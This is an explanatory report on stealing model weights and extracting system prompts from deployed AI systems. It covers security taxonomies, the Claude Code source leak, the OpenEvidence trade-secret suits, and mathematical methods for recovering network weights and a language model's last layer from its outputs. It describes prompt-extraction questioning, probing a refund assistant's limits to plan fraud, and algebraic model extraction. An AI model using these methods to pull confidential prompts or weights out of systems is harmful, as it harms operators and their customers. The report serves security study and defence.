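# Theft of Model Weights and Extraction of System Prompts from Deployed AI Systems

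## What can be taken from a deployed AI system

Model weights and system prompts are two kinds of confidential material that can be taken from companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that an operator, the company offering the service, places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. Weights can leak like other files, through a break-in, a disloyal employee or a careless upload. System prompts can leak the same way, but outsiders can also recover them by questioning the system. Competitors, criminals and intelligence services have reasons to want this material, whether to copy a product or to learn its rules before attacking it.

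Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many operators don't train their own model but rent one from a developer through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the model without being able to download it. The developer then holds the weights and the operator holds the prompt, so someone who breaks into the operator's servers can steal the prompt but not the weights.

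A hypothetical shop has a support assistant on its website. The shop rents the model and has written a system prompt of about a page, mostly about tone and the returns policy. One line lets the assistant approve any refund under $200 without asking anybody. Another tells it to send any customer who has had three refunds in a day to an employee. Customers can see the chat window but not those two lines.

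### The path of a request

Each time a customer sends a message, such as a refund request for a broken kettle, the shop's server fetches the system prompt from a configuration file or database, puts it before the message and sends the combined text to the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the program logic of ordinary software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. The comparison reflects the prompt's value, since the prompt is the part of the product that the shop wrote. It is weaker on secrecy, because ordinary program code can stay on the server while customers see only its results, whereas a system prompt goes into the same text as the customer's words.

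A deployed system may have a filter before or after the model, which is a rule or separate model that blocks or changes certain requests or answers. A simple filter is a list of banned words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate filters that use a second language model to classify what users type or what the main model produces. The word list, the score above which the filter blocks, and the second model's weights are secrets kept on the servers of whoever runs the filter. Operators also write filtering criteria into the system prompt, so these criteria leak whenever the prompt does. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a non-profit security foundation's list of risks, gives the example of an instruction to answer every request about another user with a fixed apology.

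The developer stores the model's weights as files and loads copies into the memory of the machines that answer requests. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes. The model uses the text it receives to compute logits, which are scores for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models produce a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer and that the developer may show, shorten or hide. Anyone trying to copy a model would want its logits and reasoning traces, because both contain information that the final answer lacks.

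The shop could also have used a fine-tuned model, which is a general model trained further for a particular job on chosen data, such as old support conversations. Full fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Another method, which takes less computation, leaves them unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software combines with the originals. In the common low-rank design, the software corrects a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers (about 67 million) by adding the product of two thin matrices, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192. The thin matrices hold 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original. An adapter's small size makes it easy to steal, but it is useless without the model it modifies. If anyone can download that model, stealing the adapter gives a thief the results of all the private training.

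A language model cannot move money itself, so to refund the kettle it writes a structured request to a tool, here the shop's payment software. The model needs a description of each tool and its inputs, which operators commonly supply in the same text as the system prompt. The tool also needs credentials, which should be kept in a separate store and never enter the model's text. However, Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning application whose developer had put the key to a mapping service in the system prompt, so the key leaked along with the instructions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, notes that keys are often stored in the configuration files of AI agents (systems that act through tools) for convenience, and that an attacker may learn which tools an agent has by asking it.

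In the last step, the system may hand the case over under an escalation rule, which is a condition for passing a case to a human, a stricter check or a security team. The kettle is the customer's first refund of the day and costs less than $200, so the system pays the refund. The same customer's fourth claim would go to an employee. Our shop keeps this rule in the system prompt. If the payment software enforced it instead, using a counter on each customer's account, the rule would hold whatever the customer typed and would not appear in the prompt. A customer could still discover it by making four claims.

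### Why the system prompt is recoverable

The computation at the centre of all this is short enough to write down. Let *s* be the system prompt, *u* everything the user has typed, *y* the part of the answer produced so far, and *θ* the weights. At each step the model computes

P(next token | *s* + *u* + *y*; *θ*)

where the plus signs mean joining one text to the end of another. The system prompt and the user's words are stretches of a single sequence. Special markers usually show where one ends and the next begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the instructions in *s* than conflicting ones in *u*. That is a tendency, and nothing in the formula works like the access controls of an operating system, which can refuse to open a file. Nor could an operator simply remove *s* from the computation, because a prompt with no effect on the answer would be pointless. When a user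 asks for a copy of the opening instructions, the requested text is already among the inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement, in which "data and instructions are not provided in separate channels". They liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models still have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

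Even if the system never repeats a sentence of the prompt, an attacker can learn what it contains more slowly from the system's answers, because they depend on *s*. A customer of the refund assistant who claims $150 on Monday, $190 on Tuesday and $210 on Wednesday can come close to the limit without seeing the instructions. OWASP holds that attackers will almost certainly work out many of a system's restrictions by using it and watching the results. Blocking every verbatim copy protects the wording, which may be worth something to a rival, but a patient user can still learn how the system behaves by testing it.

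The weights are better protected than the system prompt. They determine how the model processes the token sequence, but they are not part of it, so the model cannot copy them out on request. An outsider has to infer the weights, *θ*, from the model's answers or steal the files that contain them.

### How weights and prompts get out

*Weight theft* means obtaining the weight files themselves. The thief then has an identical model and can run, study or further train it without the developer's knowledge. Preventing theft requires guarding servers, accounts and staff. RAND, a research organisation, grades developers' protection from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can stop.

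In *model extraction*, an attacker recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries, without breaking in. Vassilev and colleagues describe three families of methods. The first treats the model's operations as equations and solves for the weights algebraically. The second uses learning algorithms to choose the queries that will reveal the most. The third also uses physical side channels, such as the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, so the attacker needs more than a customer account.

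*Distillation* is the training of one model on the answers of another. Companies often do it legitimately, for instance to make a small, cheap model from a large one they own. It becomes disputed or illicit when the owner of the answering model has not agreed. The resulting model has its own weights and imitates the original, perhaps well on the tasks the copier asked about and poorly elsewhere. The technique MITRE lists as "Extract AI Model" is in substance distillation without permission, since the attacker repeatedly queries a private model and uses its answers as labels to train a separate model. The chapter on model extraction by Vassilev and colleagues, however, is mainly about recovering architecture and parameters. A claim that somebody "extracted" a model may therefore mean either that they calculated some of its actual parameters or that they trained an imitation, and these require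 different evidence.

*Prompt extraction* means recovering a hidden system prompt by questioning the system or studying its answers. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has only the public interface, knows neither the prompt nor the model's internals, and can ask as many questions as they like. An ordinary customer of the refund assistant is in much the same position.

Accidents and insiders can release both weights and prompts without anyone tricking the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one such accident. Open WebUI, a program that gives organisations their own chat interface to AI models, requests a list of available models whenever a user logs in. In the affected version, the server's reply contained the system prompts that administrators had set, and any ordinary user could read them. Instructing the model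 to keep its prompt confidential would not have helped, because the leak did not involve the model. An insider can leak a prompt even more easily, since an employee with permission to edit the refund assistant's prompt can copy it into an email.

### Owning a copy and learning the rules

People take this material for one of two purposes, or both. A rival shop might want the refund assistant's prompt to launch its own assistant. It would want the whole prompt, including the polished wording, and any fine-tuned weights. According to MITRE, someone who steals a model gains unlimited use of a service for which its owner charges.

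A fraudster wants the two numbers, $200 and three a day, and not the wording, because the numbers show which claims will go through without a human looking at them. This is an *intelligence objective*, meaning that the attacker collects information about how a system decides in order to plan a later operation. "Intelligence" is used here as it is in military and police work, for information that guides a decision. MITRE's catalogue covers both motives under exfiltration, the removal of data from a victim's systems. MITRE writes that attackers may steal data "for its valuable intellectual property, or for use in staging future operations". The catalogue also has a separate heading, reconnaissance, for gathering information for future operations.

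The thief's purpose determines what counts as a successful theft. Half a system prompt is a poor product, but it is all the fraudster needs if it includes the refund limit. That knowledge is useful only until the shop changes the limit to $120, whereas a copied model keeps working whatever its original owner does. The owner may also discover a copied product when someone starts selling it, but a person who has learned the refund limit gives no sign of it until the fraudulent claims begin, and perhaps not even then, because claims of $190 look like other claims.

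Weights serve both purposes. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's architecture and weights can design stronger ones. MITRE adds that an attacker with a full copy can build and test an attack offline, where the developer has little chance of noticing, and approach the live system only when the attack is ready.

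Enforcing a rule in software makes it harder to break but does little to reduce its intelligence value to a fraudster. OWASP's guidance seems to dismiss that value. It advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and says that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". OWASP sees the real risk as operators putting passwords in the prompt or leaving the model to enforce permissions that ordinary software should enforce. This is sound advice for builders, but OWASP's own example shows how disclosure can still help an attacker. A bank's chatbot prompt reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a loan ceiling of $10,000, which supposedly lets attackers exceed those amounts. They could do so only if nothing but the chatbot enforced the limits. If the bank's software checks every transaction, an attacker who knows the daily limit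 still knows to stop at $4,999.

### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify these attacks

Three widely used reference works sort the attacks by different principles. OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications on language models. Its 2025 list put system prompt leakage seventh and divided the exposed material into sensitive functionality (such as keys and database details), internal rules, filtering criteria, and permissions and user roles. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists hidden context exposure eighth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that this is the prompt-leakage entry, renamed and widened to cover any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. The 2025 edition had already dropped model theft as a category, which is understandable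 because many application builders rent their models and have no weights to lose.

MITRE classifies attacks by what the attacker is doing, so it lists taking a system prompt twice, as theft of intellectual property and as discovery of information that helps in writing malicious prompts. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, classifies attacks first by the property the attacker violates. It puts prompt extraction and model extraction under privacy compromises, where "privacy" includes the confidentiality of the model itself. It has no identifier for theft of the weight files themselves because it concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

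| Attack | OWASP | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | LLM07:2025; hidden context exposure in 2026 | AML.T0056 (as property); AML.T0069 (to plan attacks) | NISTAML.035 |
| Model extraction, including illicit distillation | No category of its own | AML.T0024.002 | NISTAML.031 |
| Weight theft by break-in | No category of its own | AML.T0025 (removal by ordinary hacking); AML.T0044 (full access to the model) | No identifier |

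MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique, from lowest to highest, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". It rates copying a model through its answers as "realized". It rates extracting a system prompt as "feasible" in the entry on intellectual property but "demonstrated" in the entry on discovery, although the attacker may do the same thing in both cases. The "feasible" rating looks out of date, since Yang and colleagues have extracted prompts from live applications on six commercial platforms.

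## What the contents and costs show about the value of models and prompts

The refund assistant's prompt is about a page long, which is short for a commercial product. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gathered prompts from commercial deployments and from three public collections of leaked ones. Some were about 4,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,000 words. They sort the contents into five kinds: the model's role, the format of its answers, the tools it can use, the reasoning steps it should follow, and safety rules. The simplest prompts set only a role, in about 100 tokens. Production prompts tend to have all five, often with repetition and rules nested inside rules.

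Some of these parts are worth much more than others. A rival could write the role and format sections of the refund assistant's prompt after chatting with it for ten minutes, because tone and layout show in every answer. An outsider could learn from the tool descriptions what the assistant can do with the shop's payment software. The rules about $200 and three refunds a day are business logic that reflects what the shop has learned about fraud and the cost of its employees' time. Safety rules set out what a system refuses and how it treats sensitive subjects, so they mostly interest people who want to get past them.

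Collections of leaked prompts are imperfect evidence of what prompts contain. Somebody questions a product, receives what looks like a prompt and posts it. The model may have made up part of the text, and usually only the operator can check. Prompts that their makers publish don't have this problem. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes system prompts. OpenAI and Google publish the code of their coding agents (programs in which a model writes and edits software), including the prompts.

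*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. It defines an agent's harness as everything except the model: the prompt, the tools, the memory, the permission checks and the loop that runs them. Eight of the agents had also appeared in an earlier edition of the study, about ninety days before. In that time, rules of behaviour moved from the prompt's prose into configuration. The paper also cites an experiment in which software improved a coding agent's harness. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and the code connecting the parts, not from changes to the system prompt alone. This is decent evidence that a coding agent's prompt is a small part of what makes it good. It is weaker evidence about a refund assistant, whose prompt contains facts about the shop that no model could know.

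### The exposure of Claude Code's source

Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic kept the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, private until it published the code by accident in March 2026. The company distributes the program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, in a compressed form that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that programmers use to turn compressed code back into the original. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed it on 31 March, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). The 59.8-megabyte file exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-hosting site GitHub, as *Inside Claude Code* reports. The company blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data was exposed.

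Barbaste and colleagues, working from one of the circulating copies, found 43 tools and a system prompt that the program assembles from 12 to 15 sections. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, counted 44 hidden feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and more than 20 unreleased features, including voice control and agents that run around the clock. A competitor could learn from these what Anthropic was planning to release.

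The code also contained a defence against distillation. When Anthropic switches it on, its servers add descriptions of fake tools to the prompt, so anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model collects false data. Because such a decoy works best against people who don't know about it, it probably lost its value faster than anything else in the leak.

The leak included no weights. Claude Code sends its requests to models on Anthropic's servers, so a competitor with all 512,000 lines still needs a model. The competitor may not need most of the lines. Barbaste and colleagues point to Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines. Its makers report scores on a standard set of programming tasks in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the comparison mixes different models and dates. The additional code in commercial products mostly handles safety,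 error recovery, cost and extensions.

By July, OpenAI's Codex CLI had adopted Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (points where users attach their own scripts) word for word, and it could import Claude Code's sessions and settings. Hooks are a user interface that Anthropic documents publicly, so a competitor could have copied them without seeing the source, and the shared vocabulary doesn't show that the leak did damage.

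### RAND's case for protecting research insights

A well-designed harness is an example of what RAND researchers call an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that such insights can be as worth protecting as weights. They include methods for training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it efficiently. An insight can be as small as a new prompt format or as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

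The argument is that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before its publication could have made each of their own models considerably more useful. Using a stolen method requires computers, data and engineers. Many thieves lack these, but they could sell the method to somebody who has them. The advantage ends when others discover the same method, which may take weeks or years.

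Insights are harder to guard than weights because they have no single location. The same training method may exist in code, in a planning document and in the heads of a dozen employees. Some of the most valuable ideas are also small. Participants in RAND's study thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

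Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways for insights to get out, and define five insight security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes against disloyal insiders, and separated networks. The fourth and fifth call for measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may need government help to carry out some of these measures. The levels build on RAND's scale for weights, partly because weights reveal some of the techniques that produced them. A developer could still choose level four for its weights and level two for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target.

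The list is based on the opinions of twenty specialists, ten of them taking part in person, who in 2025 gave each attack vector a yes-or-no rating for feasibility. They considered human routes, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference, highly feasible for attackers of every capability. The ratings help in deciding what to guard against, but they don't measure how often insights are stolen, and the report deliberately does not estimate what any particular theft would cost.

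Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. This shows that insights are very valuable, but not that secret ones are, since researchers openly published many of the ideas behind that progress, including the transformer.

### What a stolen model saves the thief

No single published figure gives the cost of a general model. In December 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing. DeepSeek noted that this left out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out staff and failed runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who in January 2025 put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million, which includes machines that DeepSeek can use for many other models. Since the computation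 that goes into frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, the largest current models have probably cost much more than DeepSeek-V3 did.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that DeepSeek came close to the leading American models with a tenth of the computing and budget, partly because of better algorithms. Their hardware estimate, in a footnote, makes the budget claim harder to accept.

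With a fine-tuned model, the extra training may be cheap, particularly with an adapter, and most of the money goes on private data and on experts who write or grade example answers. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) describes such a product, a service that answers medical questions. Members of the public can ask two questions a week of a model trained on a smaller dataset, while health professionals get free, unlimited use of the company's most powerful model. The model that the company withholds from the public is therefore partly the result of extra training data. Fine-tuned weights can also contain traces of their training data, because models memorise some of it. If the data included patients' records or customers' complaints, theft of the weights could harm those patients or customers even if the thief never launched a product.

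A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a stolen model is still worth to a thief after some months of use:

V = C − R − L

Here C is the cost the thief avoided, R is the cost of running the copy, and L is the value it has lost because newer models are better or cheaper. For a general model, the eight-month halving gives an estimate of L. After *t* months, training an equally good model costs C × 2^(−t/8), so the loss is

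L = C × (1 − 2^(−t/8))

which comes to about 65% of C after a year. Suppose that the thief runs the general model on 16 rented chips at $2 an hour each, which costs $280,320 a year.

The table also has a row for a fine-tuned version of the refund assistant, and all of its figures are invented. The shop paid experts to grade 20,000 old conversations at $4 each, and its base model is free to download. The thief needs one chip to run the model. The model loses half its value within a year as the shop's policies change and better base models come out.

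| Stolen model | Cost avoided (C) | Running cost for a year (R) | Value lost in a year (L) | Value left (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, final training run only | $5.6 million | $0.28 million | $3.62 million | $1.70 million |
| General model, counting hardware | $500 million | $0.28 million | $323.2 million | $176.5 million |
| Fine-tuned refund assistant | $80,000 | $17,520 | $40,000 | $22,480 |

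The two general rows differ by a factor of about 100, nearly all of it due to the choice of C. The low figure suits a thief who already has a research team and a data centre and would otherwise have paid only for the training run. The high figure is too high for almost any thief, because stealing weights doesn't provide hardware.

C can also be close to zero. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, so nobody needs to steal it, and a secret model that is only slightly better than the best free one saves a thief only the cost of closing that gap. The estimate therefore depends more on a developer's lead over freely available models than on what the developer spent.

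Running costs barely affect the large model's value at this scale, though serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips. These costs matter a lot for the small model, because a second chip would reduce its remaining value to about $5,000. The shop also has an advantage over its thief because it still has the 20,000 graded conversations and can use them to train a better base model next year. Someone who stole only an adapter has to keep using the old model, unless they use its answers to train a replacement.

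The rate of ageing is uncertain too, because it comes from models released up to 2023. If progress has been faster since then, a stolen model would lose value sooner. The formula also leaves out the owner's lost sales and the use of stolen weights to prepare attacks.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

By the same arithmetic, the shop's system prompt is worth little as a product. If an employee spent a week writing and testing it, the thief saves a week's pay. OpenEvidence claimed much greater value for its own prompt when it sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. In its complaint, the company called the prompt one of its "crown jewels" and alleged that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with a Florida doctor's identification number and, in November 2024, sent OpenEvidence's chatbot dozens of messages that mixed medical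 questions with requests for its instructions.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also show misappropriation, for instance that someone acquired the secret improperly.

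OpenEvidence's evidence is strongest on secrecy. It says that only a small handful of employees can see the prompt, that staff sign confidentiality agreements, that its terms of use forbid attempts to extract the prompt, and that it trained the model to resist them. The complaint is much vaguer about the prompt's value. It calls the prompt the "intellectual distillation of years of its investment, experimentation, and competitive insights" and says that a thief could skip years of work and millions of dollars of research, but it doesn't separate the prompt's share from that of the model, the data and the rest of the product. The complaint also wrongly describes a system prompt as a method of fine-tuning and says that it represents the model's underlying algorithms. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and contains none of the model's algorithms.

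OpenEvidence's valuation rose from $1 billion in February 2025 to $12 billion in January 2026, according to Lazarus (2026) in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, but this is little evidence of the prompt's value. The complaint itself attributes the product's quality to a constant supply of new medical research and mentions a partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, neither of which someone would get by copying the prompt.

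Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) makes two main objections to the trade-secret claim. The first is that OpenEvidence never identified the secret, because it did not show the prompt to the court, even under seal, or explain how it differed from prompts that companies such as Anthropic publish. The second is that Pathway obtained nothing. The brief describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. OpenEvidence did allege that Pathway had acquired and used the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they suspect but cannot yet prove. Its complaint quotes Mullie's messages but omits the chatbot's answers. Since those answers came from OpenEvidence's own system, the omission counts against the claim that the attempts worked.

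Pathway's case has a weak point too. It argues that Mullie could have typed the same messages into the public version without an account, but at two questions a week, two dozen messages would have taken twelve weeks. Pathway also says that Mullie used his real name, that as a Canadian doctor he had no American identification number to enter, and that OpenEvidence's staff had registered with Pathway under false credentials. None of this explains why he needed OpenEvidence's instructions, which firms don't usually look at when they compare a rival's answers with their own.

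No court decided who was right. OpenEvidence amended its complaint in August 2025, the same month that Doximity, a larger competitor, announced it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence dropped the suit but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Soon afterwards it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The Doximity case also ended in a settlement, which Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

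The remaining legal question is whether a prompt can be a secret if the product will reveal it to a customer who asks in the right way. Troutman (2025), an American law firm, put the question in those terms while the suits were running. According to a commentary on JD Supra, Pathway was arguing that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering, like taking apart a machine one has bought. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, think that AI is unsettling the meaning of both "readily ascertainable" and "reasonable measures". The two terms are connected here because the more easily strangers can extract prompts from live applications, the harder it is for an operator to argue that an instruction to keep quiet was a reasonable measure.

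Owners of more conventional secrets also have trouble showing misappropriation. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed, for the second time, a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging recruits to steal source code. The judge held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

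Some evidence supports the opposing view, that prompts are cheap to write, age quickly and can safely be public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published prompts and stayed in business, and the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied changed substantially within three months. But these companies sell access to models that cost a great deal to train, and competitors cannot reproduce the models from the prompts. A company that rents its model has less protection if its prompt is copied. We also cannot tell from Anthropic's decision to publish its own prompts whether another company's prompt contains something private. The shop could publish its instructions on tone without losing much, but publishing the refund limit would help fraudsters, even if that line took little effort to write.

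## What can be recovered from a model's answers in theory

An outsider who hasn't broken into any systems has only the model's answers to work with. How much they reveal depends on the kind of model and how much numerical detail comes with each answer. An outsider can calculate almost every weight of some small networks from their answers. Published methods for large language models recover one layer out of dozens, and they need an API that offers more than plain text.

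### Exact recovery of small networks

The best-understood case is a network of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. A network with two inputs and one unit might compute

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 10)

For example, a network with a single unit might compute 3 · max(0, 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 10). Its output is flat on one side of the line 2x₁ + 5x₂ = 10 and rises steadily on the other. An attacker who can choose the inputs finds two points where the slope differs, then repeatedly halves the distance between them to locate a point on the bend, such as x₁ = 5, x₂ = 0. The slope changes there by 6 in the x₁ direction and 15 in the x₂ direction, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to 5. The position of the bend then gives the constant. The attacker cannot determine the 3 separately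 from the 2 and the 5, because max(0, 6x₁ + 15x₂ − 30) is the same function, but a copy works equally well with either set of numbers.

Larger networks have more bends, and usually only one unit switches at each. When the attacker subtracts the slope on one side of a bend from the slope on the other, the contributions of all the other units cancel. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its effect and treat the rest as a smaller network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes using this method to extract a network of 100,480 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The paper compares the problem to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the key.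 Neural networks are trained for accuracy and, unlike ciphers, are not designed to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs.

The attackers in this experiment knew the number and size of the layers, could submit any numbers they liked, and received the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic. They still had trouble with deeper networks, partly because the signs of the weights were hard to determine. A slope that rises by 6 could mean that a unit with weights 2 and 5 has switched on, or that a unit with weights −2 and −5 has switched off. A wrong guess ruins the recovery of the next layer, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs.

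Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, avoided this search. They nudged the input in two opposite directions, chosen to affect one unit strongly, and compared how far the output moved. A ReLU blocks changes on its inactive side, so the larger movement shows which side is active. On a network with eight layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

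Some later papers overstate this as the extraction of a 1.2-million-parameter network. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment assumed the attacker already had the sizes of the weights, and that the existing method for finding those had failed in practice beyond the third layer. At any bend, about half the units in the previous layer are off, so the bend reveals nothing about the weights attached to them. An attacker therefore has to combine several bends that belong to the same unit, and can easily mistake a bend from a deeper layer for one of them. Liu and colleagues corrected both problems and carried out the first complete extraction whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. Their networks had eight layers of only eight units each. The largest had about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer,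 and the copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space.

### Why these methods have not reached language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists five obstacles to using these attacks on language models. One is size, since an 8-billion-parameter model is about 80,000 times as large as the digit recogniser. Language models also take tokens as input, and an attacker can't change a token slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "refund" and "return". Most use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, so they have no bends. They contain components that the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. Finally, their APIs return numbers with limited precision. Limited precision is an obstacle for other networks too. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules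 out the existing attacks for its own image networks, which are larger than earlier targets and use 16-bit arithmetic.

Researchers have made progress on networks whose units have smooth outputs, which curve without a sharp bend. The curvature of a unit's output depends on the direction of its weights. By measuring curvature in many directions, an attacker obtains a sum of simple matrices, one for each unit, and can try to separate them. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) tested this on small image classifiers built from transformers, the same design as language models. With 8,193 queries to one block of the network, the attack recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. It then fitted the block's remaining weights. With this copy in place of the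 original block, the classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked a more complicated kind of block that many current language models use. They tested blocks from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whose weights are public, so they could check their results. When the target computed in high precision, the median error of the recovered blocks was below 1%. At lower precision it stayed below 5%, but they did not recover every stored weight in any of those tests.

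Both experiments let the attacker feed numbers directly into a block inside the model and read its output. An API customer can do neither, because the earlier layers process the text before it reaches the block and the later layers process what the block produces. Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved". Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker might get direct access where a company runs different parts of a model separately. That would make the method a danger to some unusual deployments, but not yet to ordinary chatbots.

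### The last layer of a language model

Attacks on ReLU networks start at the input and work forward. With language models it turned out to be easier to start at the other end, because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication:

z = W g(p)

Here *p* is the text so far, and *g(p)* is the hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers that the rest of the model computes from *p*. The number *h* is also called the model's width. *W* is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and *z* is the resulting list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*.

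Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). One prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2) and therefore the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). A second produces (3, 1) and the logits (3, 1, 4, 5). A third produces (5, 0) and the logits (5, 0, 5, 10), which are twice the second list minus the first. Every new list will be a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width *h* is 2 without seeing a hidden vector.

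For a real model, the attacker collects the logits from *n* prompts, with *n* somewhat larger than *h*, and makes them the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the unknown hidden vectors. A product of this kind cannot have more than *h* independent columns. A singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, rewrites the matrix as

Q = U Σ Vᵀ

where *Σ* holds the singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. In exact arithmetic, *h* of them would be above zero. Rounding errors make the rest tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop and counts the values before it.

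The same calculation almost gives *W*. The first *h* columns of *UΣ* equal *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible matrix of *h* by *h* numbers. The logits cannot reveal *G*, because

(WG)(G⁻¹ g(p)) = W g(p)

so a model with the last layer *WG* and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would give identical answers.

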